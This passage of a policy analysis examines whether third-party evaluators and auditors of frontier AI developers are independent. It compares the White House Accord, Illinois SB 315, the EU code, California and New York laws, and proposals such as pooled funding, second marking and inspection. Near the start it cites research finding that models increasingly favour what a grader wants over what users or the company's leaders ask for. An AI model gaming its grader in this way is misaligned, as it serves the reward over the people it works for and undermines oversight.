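The independent evaluators have published a lot under their own names. METR lists eight assessments of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, risk reports or monitoring systems between March and early November 2026, and the list is incomplete. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its studies alongside its contributions to system cards, including one for GPT-5.6 in July. Apollo is now a for-profit company, but it still publishes findings that a client might not welcome. Its research with OpenAI showed that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users or OpenAI's leaders ask for.

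Evaluators owned by large companies have been less visible. Deloitte's warning about Claude Opus 4 reached the public through Anthropic's system card, in Anthropic's words, and Faculty's work on the same model also appeared there. These examples are not enough to establish that consultancies publish less because they have more business to protect.

SecureBio, an independent charity, publishes its own reports on OpenAI's models, but its work for Anthropic has appeared mainly in Anthropic's system cards, as Deloitte's did. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods, while Anthropic often used SecureBio to supply a test that Anthropic then ran. The terms of the contract may therefore explain much of the difference that seems to come from ownership.

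Funding also affects what evaluators publish. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can afford to spend weeks writing for the public. A consultancy normally writes for the client that pays it and may see no reason to publish even a flattering report.

Comparing Gryphon's publications before and after Deloitte bought it wouldn't settle the question either. Deloitte announced the purchase in April 2024, when outside testing of leading models had barely begun. At most four of the 20 reports in the *Audit Cards* survey are from before then. The growth of the field could explain any later increase in the Gryphon team's AI publications, and a move to other health work could explain any decrease.

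The two surveys also don't isolate the effect of a purchase. None of the seven outside reports that Staufer and colleagues scored came from a firm bought by a larger company, and the Belfer researchers studied how companies and policymakers responded to findings. A study of purchases could examine only Gryphon and Faculty, and Accenture has owned Faculty for less than a year.

The models also change between tests. An evaluator might report fewer dangers after its sale because the developer had improved its safeguards, or more because the new model was more capable. Distinguishing these causes from a change in candour would require two evaluators with different owners and similar access to test the same model at the same time.

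Unpublished reports make all such comparisons harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators complete 100 evaluations and find a serious danger in 30. If developers allow them to publish 80% of the reassuring reports but only 40% of the worrying ones, the public sees 56 reassuring reports and 12 worrying ones. Serious dangers appear in only 18% of the published reports, though evaluators found them in 30% of evaluations, even if every published report is honest. A researcher would therefore need a list of all evaluations, including the unpublished ones.

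Developers may also try to buy the evaluators they already use. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire had accepted, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors would have been part of OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment already looks a lot like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. The assessment may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public will learn only what Goodfire publishes.

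## What do current rules require of an evaluator's independence?

Current rules mostly leave open whether a consultancy that both tests and resells a developer's models counts as independent. Ownership is a clearer case, since Goodfire would not have counted as an outside assessor of OpenAI if OpenAI had bought it. The most detailed rule, in an Illinois law, takes effect in 2028. It covers auditors who check whether a developer has followed the law and the developer's own safety policy, so it mostly doesn't cover the specialists who test models for dangers.

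### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators check those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. These commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

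The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

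The deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is supposed to check. A company could agree a narrow scope with the auditor in December, then write its standards in January to fit that scope. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract.

Companies that had not already started looking for an auditor had four weeks from the announcement to choose one. A company with so little time will probably pick a firm it already works with, because the two have already agreed on confidentiality and security. Such a firm is also the most likely to have other business with the company.

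None of the six appears to have publicly named an auditor under the Accord yet. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Either company might present one of these organisations as its external auditor, but testing a model differs from checking a company's internal controls.

### Who is qualified to be an auditor?

Two firms that sell audits to technology companies complained about the Accord in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the Accord doesn't specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai gave the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope for its assessment and then reports favourably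 on those controls.

Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Where appropriate, an outside body would also accredit them after checking their competence and impartiality. A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

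Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, and rules requiring accreditation would give it and A-LIGN an advantage over unaccredited competitors. These might include specialist evaluators such as METR, which know far more about testing models for dangers but have less experience of formal audits.

The complaint still seems right, because the gap exists no matter who profits from closing it. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Desai cites, as an example of progress, a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. That service could be useful to a bank that buys AI agents, but an auditor qualified to provide it might know nothing about pathogens.

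### Illinois will require audits from 2028

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

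The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as in the client-pays model. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large consultancy with no such staff could meet the experience requirement by having contracted with a few outside specialists.

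The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer sets danger thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to add safeguards once a model makes novices ten times better at planning a biological attack. If it tests a model, finds that it makes novices six times better, and releases it without those safeguards, it has followed its framework. The auditor can report full compliance without considering whether ten was a sensible threshold.

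The Act's independence rule doesn't apply to the evaluators who measure uplift. A developer has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, summarise how far they were involved. But it could hire an evaluator it partly owns, as long as it used a different firm for the audit.

The Act could still make evaluations more reliable indirectly. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so Illinois could enforce a promise in that framework to use only evaluators that have no other business with the developer. The Act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer toned down an evaluator's warning in a system card, the auditor could ask for the original report and compare the two. A developer can defend itself by showing that its statement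 was reasonable and made in good faith, which may not be hard when the evidence is uncertain.

### What is a "financial interest"?

The Act doesn't define the term. On a narrow reading, it means something like owning shares in the other company or lending it money. A consultancy that resells a developer's models could then audit the developer if neither owned part of the other. On a broad reading, it covers any arrangement that lets one company profit from the other's success, so the reseller would not be allowed to audit the developer.

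The next sentence of the Act, which allows a developer to pay the auditor "for its services", can support either reading. This permission would be unnecessary if "financial interest" meant only shares and loans, so it favours the broad reading. But the sentence's main purpose is to ban fees that depend on the result, and it doesn't limit "services" to auditing, so a consultancy could argue that it may also accept payment for other work.

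A very broad reading would be impractical. The Act sets no minimum size for a financial interest, and a large consultancy's pension fund probably owns shares in Google's parent company. The consultancy's staff probably use several developers' models every day. If all of this counted, Google might struggle to find any large firm to audit it. The attorney general or a court will probably have to settle on an interpretation between the two readings.

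Consolidation creates a further problem because the Illinois Act's ban on financial interests mentions only the developer and the third-party auditor, not their affiliates. The Act does count a developer's affiliates (companies that control it, are controlled by it or have the same owner) when measuring its revenue. A consultancy could set up a subsidiary to do the audits while the parent resold the developer's models, and argue that the subsidiary had no financial interest in the developer. A court might reject that argument because the parent would still collect the subsidiary's profits and control its managers' careers, but the Act would be clearer if the ban also covered the auditor's affiliates.

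The disclosure rules have a similar gap. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the firm manages conflicts, but it doesn't expressly have to list the conflicts of the firm or its owner. A report could disclose that an auditor's spouse works for the developer and still omit that the firm earns, say, $40 million a year from reselling the developer's models.

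The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, standards with that name require auditors to be independent, so they might fill some of these gaps. But accountants wrote them for audits of financial statements, and the Act doesn't specify which standards apply to a safety audit.

### Who enforces the Illinois law?

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the audit duty, and private citizens can't sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest developers the duty covers have annual revenue of $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of their revenue for a year. Only developers face these penalties. The Act adds no penalty for an auditor who deliberately ignores a violation, though the auditor might be sued under other laws.

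Publication may make auditors more careful. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The lead auditor has to sign the report, so a named person's reputation is at stake. The developer can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted version, which makes it harder for officials to notice that an auditor was too lenient.

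The Act also doesn't address the purchase of an auditor. A developer that bought its auditor would have a financial interest in it and couldn't hire it for the next annual audit. If a reseller bought the auditor during an audit, neither the auditor nor the developer would have to tell the state, and the new owner could influence the final report. Whether the developer could hire the same firm the following year would depend on how officials interpret "financial interest".

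Developers can follow a federal standard instead of Illinois's rules if the state accepts it as equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois, unlike states with similar laws, accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. The Accord probably wouldn't qualify in its current form, because it doesn't define an independent auditor and isn't legally binding.

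*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory. Trial audits could show which firms can do the work. They would also let consultancies build relationships with developers before the independence rule applies.

### The EU code covers the testing itself

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating dangerous-capability evaluators. Signing it is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law that the European Commission enforces. The safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). These are broadly the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do widespread damage.

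Companies that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test their models. An encyclopaedia article of the same name describes two exemptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, judged partly by comparing their benchmark scores. The second is for a company that can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

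The second exemption matters most for consolidation. In the earlier example with only two biology evaluators, there was a 49% chance that both had business ties to the developer. If those ties disqualified them, the developer could skip outside testing. A strict view of independence could therefore reduce outside testing when experts are scarce. Under a lenient view, the developer could use a conflicted evaluator, which may well be better than using none, as long as readers know about the conflict.

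The code lets a developer choose its evaluator, but the regulator sees some of the results. The developer must submit a report on the model before release, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the things the developer must document. A regulator who read several reports could notice that one evaluator was always more lenient than the others.

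Whether a reseller such as Accenture counts as independent will depend on how the Commission interprets the word, as will whether an evaluator sold to a reseller still does. An evaluator sold to the developer would lose its independence on any interpretation.

### Other laws

Unlike Illinois, California started by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed two laws, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing "covered" audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

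AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (MLex, 2026). If the state can remove an auditor from its register, that threat could be stronger than the penalties in Illinois, because the auditor would lose all its covered work. But AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, which probably excludes a biology test that a developer commissions voluntarily. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, although both prepare for later laws that might. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

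New York's requirements are less clear. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that the state's RAISE Act requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which analysed the amended law, states that neither New York nor California requires independent audits of these developers. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* also finds that New York leaves outside assessment almost entirely to developers. The law firm is probably right, since New York changed the law substantially after passing it.

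Laws in related fields go further. Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares Illinois's rules with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Under that Act, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Such a rule would stop a consultancy from auditing a safeguard it had just helped design, but it might not stop a reseller, whose sales work may be unrelated to the matters under audit.

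Under New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute a tool, including a reseller, can't be its independent auditor. A consultancy that had installed a tool for its clients would therefore have to leave the audit to someone else. The city's law may be too narrow to change what employers do, but its definition of an independent auditor is stricter than anything that applies to dangerous-capability evaluations.

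### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary AEF-1 standard applies directly to third-party evaluators. As Bak-Coleman pointed out, it requires an evaluator owned by a competitor of the company it tests to disclose that ownership, but doesn't expressly forbid it. An evaluator bought by a rival developer could therefore disclose the ownership and continue testing the company, at least under that provision.

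A consultancy that resells models is normally a partner of the developer, so a rule about competitors wouldn't apply to it. The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators is much stricter and would exclude a firm with other significant business with the developer. But the letter is a request to developers, who haven't agreed to it as a group.

Under its own conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts where it can and discloses any that remain in its reports on companies. Readers of the findings therefore see the disclosure, which is better than leaving it on a funding page. Gyges used METR's disclosure about social ties with AI company employees to criticize METR publicly, which suggests that the policy can reveal information that is awkward for an evaluator. But METR applies the policy to itself, and nobody outside METR can punish it for leaving something out.

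Brundage and colleagues made a narrower recommendation in January 2026, that lead auditors, the people in charge of an audit, hold no equity in the company they audit. Otherwise, a lead auditor who owned $300,000 of shares in a developer would lose $30,000 if a critical report cut the share price by 10%.

Such a rule is easy to check, but it doesn't cover the larger conflicts from an owner's other business. In the earlier example, the consultancy would lose $50 million if an alarming report ended a quarter of its resale business. A lead auditor with no shares could still depend on that consultancy for pay and promotion.

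Brundage now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which endorsed the Illinois bill. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. METR has a similar policy. Free model use can be worth a lot, but it can't pay salaries, so losing it would limit an evaluator's research without threatening its survival.

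However, refusing payment doesn't guarantee that the public sees the results. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure computing environment designed to hide the test questions from Google and the model's internals from AVERI. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Neither organisation published a safety score. Confidentiality was reasonable here because AVERI was trying out the method on a small model, but a rule that covered only funding would also have allowed a secret report on a dangerous one.

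### Would any rule stop a reseller from evaluating?

None of the rules that apply to AI developers clearly bars a consultancy from both reselling a developer's model and testing it for dangerous capabilities, as Accenture may do for Anthropic. The EU code might, if the Commission decides that a reseller isn't independent. Illinois might bar the consultancy from doing the annual audit, but the consultancy could keep testing the model while another firm did the audit. The auditor wouldn't have to comment on the consultancy's sales unless they affected whether the developer had complied with the Act.

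The Accord does not cover a reseller's conflict of interest because it does not define independence. The equity rule does not cover it either, as long as the lead auditor owns no shares. AEF-1 relies on disclosure even when a competitor owns the evaluator, so it is unlikely to ban a reseller, whose conflict is usually milder. METR's policy would require disclosure if the consultancy chose to adopt it.

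| Rule | Who it covers | Ties it bars | What the evaluator or developer must disclose | If someone buys the evaluator | Who enforces it | A consultancy that resells the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | None defined | No rule on conflicts | No rule | Nobody; voluntary | Ignored |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Auditors of large developers | Financial interest either way; fees that depend on the result | Conflicts of the audit's staff | No specific rule; the developer can't hire an auditor it owns | State attorney general | Possibly barred as auditor; ignored as evaluator |
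| EU code of practice | External evaluators of models with systemic risk | Ties that end independence | External evaluations, in the model report | Must still be independent | European Commission, through the AI Act | Depends on interpretation |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators that adopt it | Competitor ownership not expressly barred | Ownership by a competitor | Disclose if the buyer is a competitor | Voluntary | Probably disclosure at most |
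| METR's policy | METR | Money from AI companies; donations from frontier company employees | Conflicts it can't remove | No specific rule | METR | Disclosure, if the consultancy adopted it |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Lead auditors, as a recommendation | Equity in the audited company | Not part of the equity rule | Not part of the equity rule | Nobody | Ignored by the equity rule |

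## Which further safeguards could work, and what would they cost?

A strict rule against evaluators that resell a developer's models would disqualify some of the few people who can do the work, and the developer would still choose its evaluator from the rest. Other proposals are meant to keep those people working while reducing the pressure on them. The mildest would reorganise a single firm, and the most drastic would have governments do the testing.

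### Separating evaluators from the rest of the firm

Britain's four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) already run their audit practices separately from their other businesses. In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, published principles for what it calls operational separation. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), a paper from an audit think tank, explains how it works. A board with a majority of independent members oversees each firm's audit practice. The practice keeps its own accounts, trades with the rest of the firm at market prices and must earn at least 75% of its revenue from audit work. Auditors get no reward for bringing sales to the rest of the firm. The firms finished a three-year transition in October 2024, according to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024).

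If Accenture followed these principles, nobody who sells Claude would have a say in the evaluators' pay. Marc Warner would probably have to stop running Faculty or step down as Accenture's chief technology officer. Accenture would also need to move the evaluators into a new unit, because Faculty mostly does consulting and software work and so would fail the 75% test.

Separation is meant to make evaluators more candid. In the earlier example, an owner with other business put $200 million at risk by reporting a danger. If separation worked perfectly, the evaluators would worry only about their own unit's $10 million. They would then have about as much to lose as a small specialist does, and the owner could still shrink or close a unit that annoyed an important customer.

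The evidence that separation improves audits is weak. CPIA relied mostly on what the firms and their independent board members told it, and some of those board members warned against overstating their influence. The regulator also changed its supervision and the firms invested more in quality during the same years, so CPIA found it difficult to attribute any particular improvement to separation. CPIA (2026) reported that in the latest inspections, each of the four firms had good results on at least 89% of the audits examined, compared with 46% for firms outside the largest six. That gap may not be due to separation, because the big firms differ from the small ones in many other ways.

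The firms said separation was expensive and doubted that much smaller firms could afford all of it. Separation is also voluntary. The FRC said in *Operational Separation* (2024) that it would seek powers to enforce the principles, but the government dropped the planned bill in January 2026. A consultancy that voluntarily separated its AI evaluators could merge them back whenever the arrangement became inconvenient.

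### Conditions on purchases

A competition authority could make separation binding by making it a condition of approving a purchase. It could also require the buyer to release staff from non-compete agreements, or to let other evaluators use the acquired firm's question sets and marking rubrics. These conditions would protect the field's ability to evaluate models even if the acquired team stopped testing.

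Existing merger law doesn't fit the problem well. In 2025, US buyers generally had to notify the authorities only of deals above $126.4 million, and CrowdStrike is reportedly paying $95 million for Dreadnode. The authorities can challenge smaller deals, but they must first notice them and then argue that the purchase may substantially reduce competition. Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon probably didn't reduce competition much, since it removed no supplier. A developer's purchase of an evaluator that its rivals use would be easier to challenge.

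A buyer could avoid the conditions by hiring the team without buying the firm. Strict conditions would also lower the price investors could expect for a company like Irregular, so they might put less money into evaluators. A rule that required evaluators only to tell clients and regulators about a pending sale would cost little and give developers time to look for a replacement.

### Taking the choice away from developers

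Making developers change evaluators every few years does little if they can choose the next one, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed. Rotation also wastes expertise. If there were only two biology teams, one testing Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, they could swap after three years and both keep their income. But each team would have to learn how a new developer trains its models, and would arrive knowing its competitor's secrets.

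Tech Policy Press proposes combining rotation with a fund that selects and pays the evaluators. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly because competition authorities may object when rivals pool money. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

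*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* sets out a fuller version, in which the law requires developers to pay for evaluations. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan with the question, the methods and the evidence they need. This could improve the scope of evaluations as well as their candour, because the developer would no longer settle the plan in a private contract. The developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement.

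The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work and would not see their findings. It would reserve some money for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators couldn't sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. Apollo, which sells monitoring software through a separate arm, might have to choose between selling to a developer and testing its models. METR refuses money from AI companies, so it would have to decide whether a compulsory levy counts as such money.

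Making contributions compulsory matters because donors can let a voluntary fund run out. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. US companies, by contrast, have to pay the fees that fund their audit regulator.

### One design, worked through

Suppose a public body assigns biology evaluators to six developers, a pooled fund pays the evaluators, and another team re-marks some of the results. The figures are invented, except for the four weeks of testing, which match the 20 business days in the EU code.

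Each developer releases four models a year that need a full biology evaluation, which makes 24 in total. A team of six specialists spends four weeks on each one, or 24 person-weeks. Each specialist has 40 weeks a year for this work. The body picks six of the 24 evaluations at random, and specialists from another team mark the participants' plans again without seeing the original marks or knowing who had used the model. Each re-marking takes four person-weeks. In two other evaluations a year, a problem is serious enough that another team repeats the whole evaluation.

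| Person-weeks in a year | Three teams of six | Two teams of six |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 720 | 480 |
| 24 full evaluations | 576 | 576 |
| Six second markings | 24 | 24 |
| Two full repeats | 48 | 48 |
| Left over | 72 | 168 short |

The work needs seven secure sites. Each developer needs one where outsiders can test an unreleased model without being able to copy it. The second markers don't need the model, but they need a secure site to read the plans, which could themselves be dangerous.

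At $400,000 a year each, 18 specialists cost $7.2 million. Participants and computing cost $500,000 per evaluation, or $13 million for the 24 evaluations and two repeats. Seven secure sites at $1 million each and $3 million for administration bring the total to about $30 million, or $5 million per developer. Tests for cyber attacks and other dangers would cost extra. Even so, $5 million is half the smallest contribution that Tech Policy Press suggested, so a shortage of specialists is likely to limit testing before a shortage of money does.

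Second marking a quarter of evaluations could be enough to keep the small specialist in the earlier example honest, provided evaluators are centrally assigned. If a second marker notices soft marking half the time, an evaluator that marks softly has a 12.5% chance of exposure. The specialist, with $50 million to lose from a scandal, needed a 20% chance before honesty was more profitable. Under central assignment, the developer can't drop the specialist. If the developer could still do $2 million of damage, perhaps by withdrawing free access for research, honesty would be more profitable once the chance of exposure exceeded 4%.

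The design works less well for a reseller. Central assignment protects the $10 million that the reseller earns from evaluations, but leaves the other $190 million at risk. A scandal would cost the reseller $1 billion, so the chance of exposure would have to be 19% to offset that risk. The body would have to check nearly two in five evaluations to reach that level, or exclude resellers.

Even honest experts disagree, so one gap between two sets of marks proves little, but repeated gaps in the same direction are more informative. If an honest team's marks are equally likely to be more or less reassuring than the second marker's, there is only a 1.6% chance that they will be more reassuring six times in a row. But with three teams and six second markings a year, collecting six comparisons for each team would take three years. Marking all 24 evaluations twice would provide eight comparisons per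 team each year, but would use up all 72 spare person-weeks.

### Where the design breaks

With only two teams, the design is 168 person-weeks short, the equivalent of seven full evaluations. The body would have to leave some models untested, drop the checks or make developers wait. Training more people for each team would eventually fix that shortage, but it wouldn't create an independent second opinion.

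The two teams would always mark each other's work, and both would know it. They might go easy on each other, or mark too harshly because they compete for the same assignments. If they disagreed, nobody could settle the matter. And if each team had a 70% chance of business ties to a developer, as in the earlier example, both would be free of such ties only 9% of the time.

The body could avoid some of this by assigning individuals instead of firms, as Anthropic did for its own expert panel. Government scientists or a foreign institute could also do the second marking, which takes only four person-weeks and doesn't require access to the model. The second marking looks like the most practical part of the design to start with.

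### Delay and leaks

Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. Four weeks of testing and another two of second marking would take up most of that time. Doing the second marking after release would avoid the extra delay, but the second markers would then find any mistakes too late to affect that release. A developer could also start the evaluation on an earlier version of the model, though the evaluators might then miss abilities that appeared later in training.

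Developers already worry about leaks to rivals, and central assignment would increase the risk because each team would see several companies' unreleased models. Keeping a team with one developer for a year at a time would reduce that risk. Developers could also restrict note-taking and require evaluators to work on site.

Staff of Humane Intelligence, which itself evaluates AI, helped write *Key Institutional Considerations*. The paper warns that companies would be deterred from granting access if their secrets were poorly protected, but could use excessive protection to withhold evidence or suppress findings. It proposes that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that evaluators who mishandle secrets lose their status. If an evaluator still can't get the evidence, it should be able to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, so that a developer can't pass by refusing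 access.

Some critics think the lack of consequences is a bigger problem than cost or delay. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports the argument of Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour unless somebody also makes the companies fix what the testers find. On that view, a $30 million testing system without such enforcement could leave the public no safer.

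### Inspecting the evaluators

Inspectors could check evaluators' work without changing who hires the evaluators. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects auditors' work, and there is fairly good evidence that this helps.

Some foreign governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, even those with clients listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups looked similar before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusting their profits.

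In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Defond and Lennox found that auditors became more willing to criticise clients' controls after inspectors reported more deficiencies. Some of the criticism went to clients whose accounts contained errors, so it wasn't purely defensive. Audit fees also rose, which suggests the extra work cost money. But inspections may benefit clients too. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* found that non-US companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets, and that the effects were larger where no local regulator carried out inspections.

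The PCAOB's reports also seem to identify weak auditors. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that among firms the PCAOB inspects every three years, clients of those with reports that found serious deficiencies were more likely to correct their accounts later. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that most of the evidence favours inspection, but acknowledges that the model has strong critics.

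An inspector of AI evaluators wouldn't need to be a virologist to check whether the evaluator marked every plan, recorded changes to its rubric and reported the result it found. The inspector could also keep a list of all evaluations, including unpublished ones, so that developers couldn't hide worrying reports. Judging whether the rubric was good would take a virologist, however, and the inspectorate would have to recruit one from the same small group as the evaluators do. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that inspectors examine a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations, and pause new assignments for evaluators with serious deficiencies. If there were only two biology teams, pausing one would leave only the other to take new assignments.

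### Licences and the FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organisation would need a licence as well as inspection. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), led by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would create such licences nationally. The bill was still waiting in two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and in October *Key Institutional Considerations* still listed it as only introduced. Committee approval wouldn't guarantee a quick vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

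The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their safety framework, monitoring and response to risks were adequate. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The assessment would be broader than the audit in Illinois, which checks whether a developer followed its own rules.

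Several provisions would help keep reports candid. The organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before the government saw it. Officials could review redactions that seemed too broad, and could order another assessment to try to reproduce the findings. The organisation could subcontract part of the work to specialists, such as a biology team, but they would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

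The bill also deals directly with purchases. An organisation would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and would lose the licence if a "material change" compromised that independence. A licensed evaluator would almost certainly lose its licence if OpenAI bought it, but if a reseller bought it, the outcome would depend on regulations that officials haven't written.

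But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model and takes no corporate donations, wants a competitive market of verifiers and expects the threat of losing a licence to keep them honest. Evidence from credit ratings and vehicle inspections suggests competition for clients could instead make them lenient.

The bill would also protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Small evaluators might be unable to get insurance without this protection, but it would also leave them with less to lose by concealing a danger. The threat of losing the licence would partly make up for this, because the government would revoke it if a verified model's safeguards proved inadequate and the organisation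 hadn't identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes. That could encourage false alarms, since reporting every possible weakness would be the safest way to keep a licence.

The duty to hire an organisation would begin a year after the government first licensed one with enough capacity, so it would never begin if none qualified. The bill would at least reveal the shortage by requiring an annual report to Congress on how many organisations exist, how much work they can take on and what threatens their independence.

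OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support suggests that it considers the costs bearable, although it may also prefer a single federal system to different state laws. Fathom's main complaint is that the bill would let the government do too little before a catastrophe was imminent.

### An industry body

Developers may set up their own system first. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing something similar, according to Rubio-Licht.

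Such a body could improve scope by subjecting every developer's model to the same tests. It could also build a permanent team with better pay and facilities than a small non-profit can offer. But if it hired most of the biology specialists, few people would be left to check its work.

FINRA works partly because brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a government agency supervises FINRA itself. A voluntary AI body would struggle to fail a member's model if the member could resign and release the model anyway. Its members would also share an interest in avoiding alarming results that might lead to tougher laws.

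Elon Musk has suggested that developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals would certainly have the skills and no reason to hide each other's faults, but they would have reason to exaggerate them. After the reaction to Meta's investment in Scale AI, few companies seem likely to give a competitor an unreleased model. Developers could keep some of the benefit by sharing only their tests and letting a neutral body run them.

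### Testing by governments

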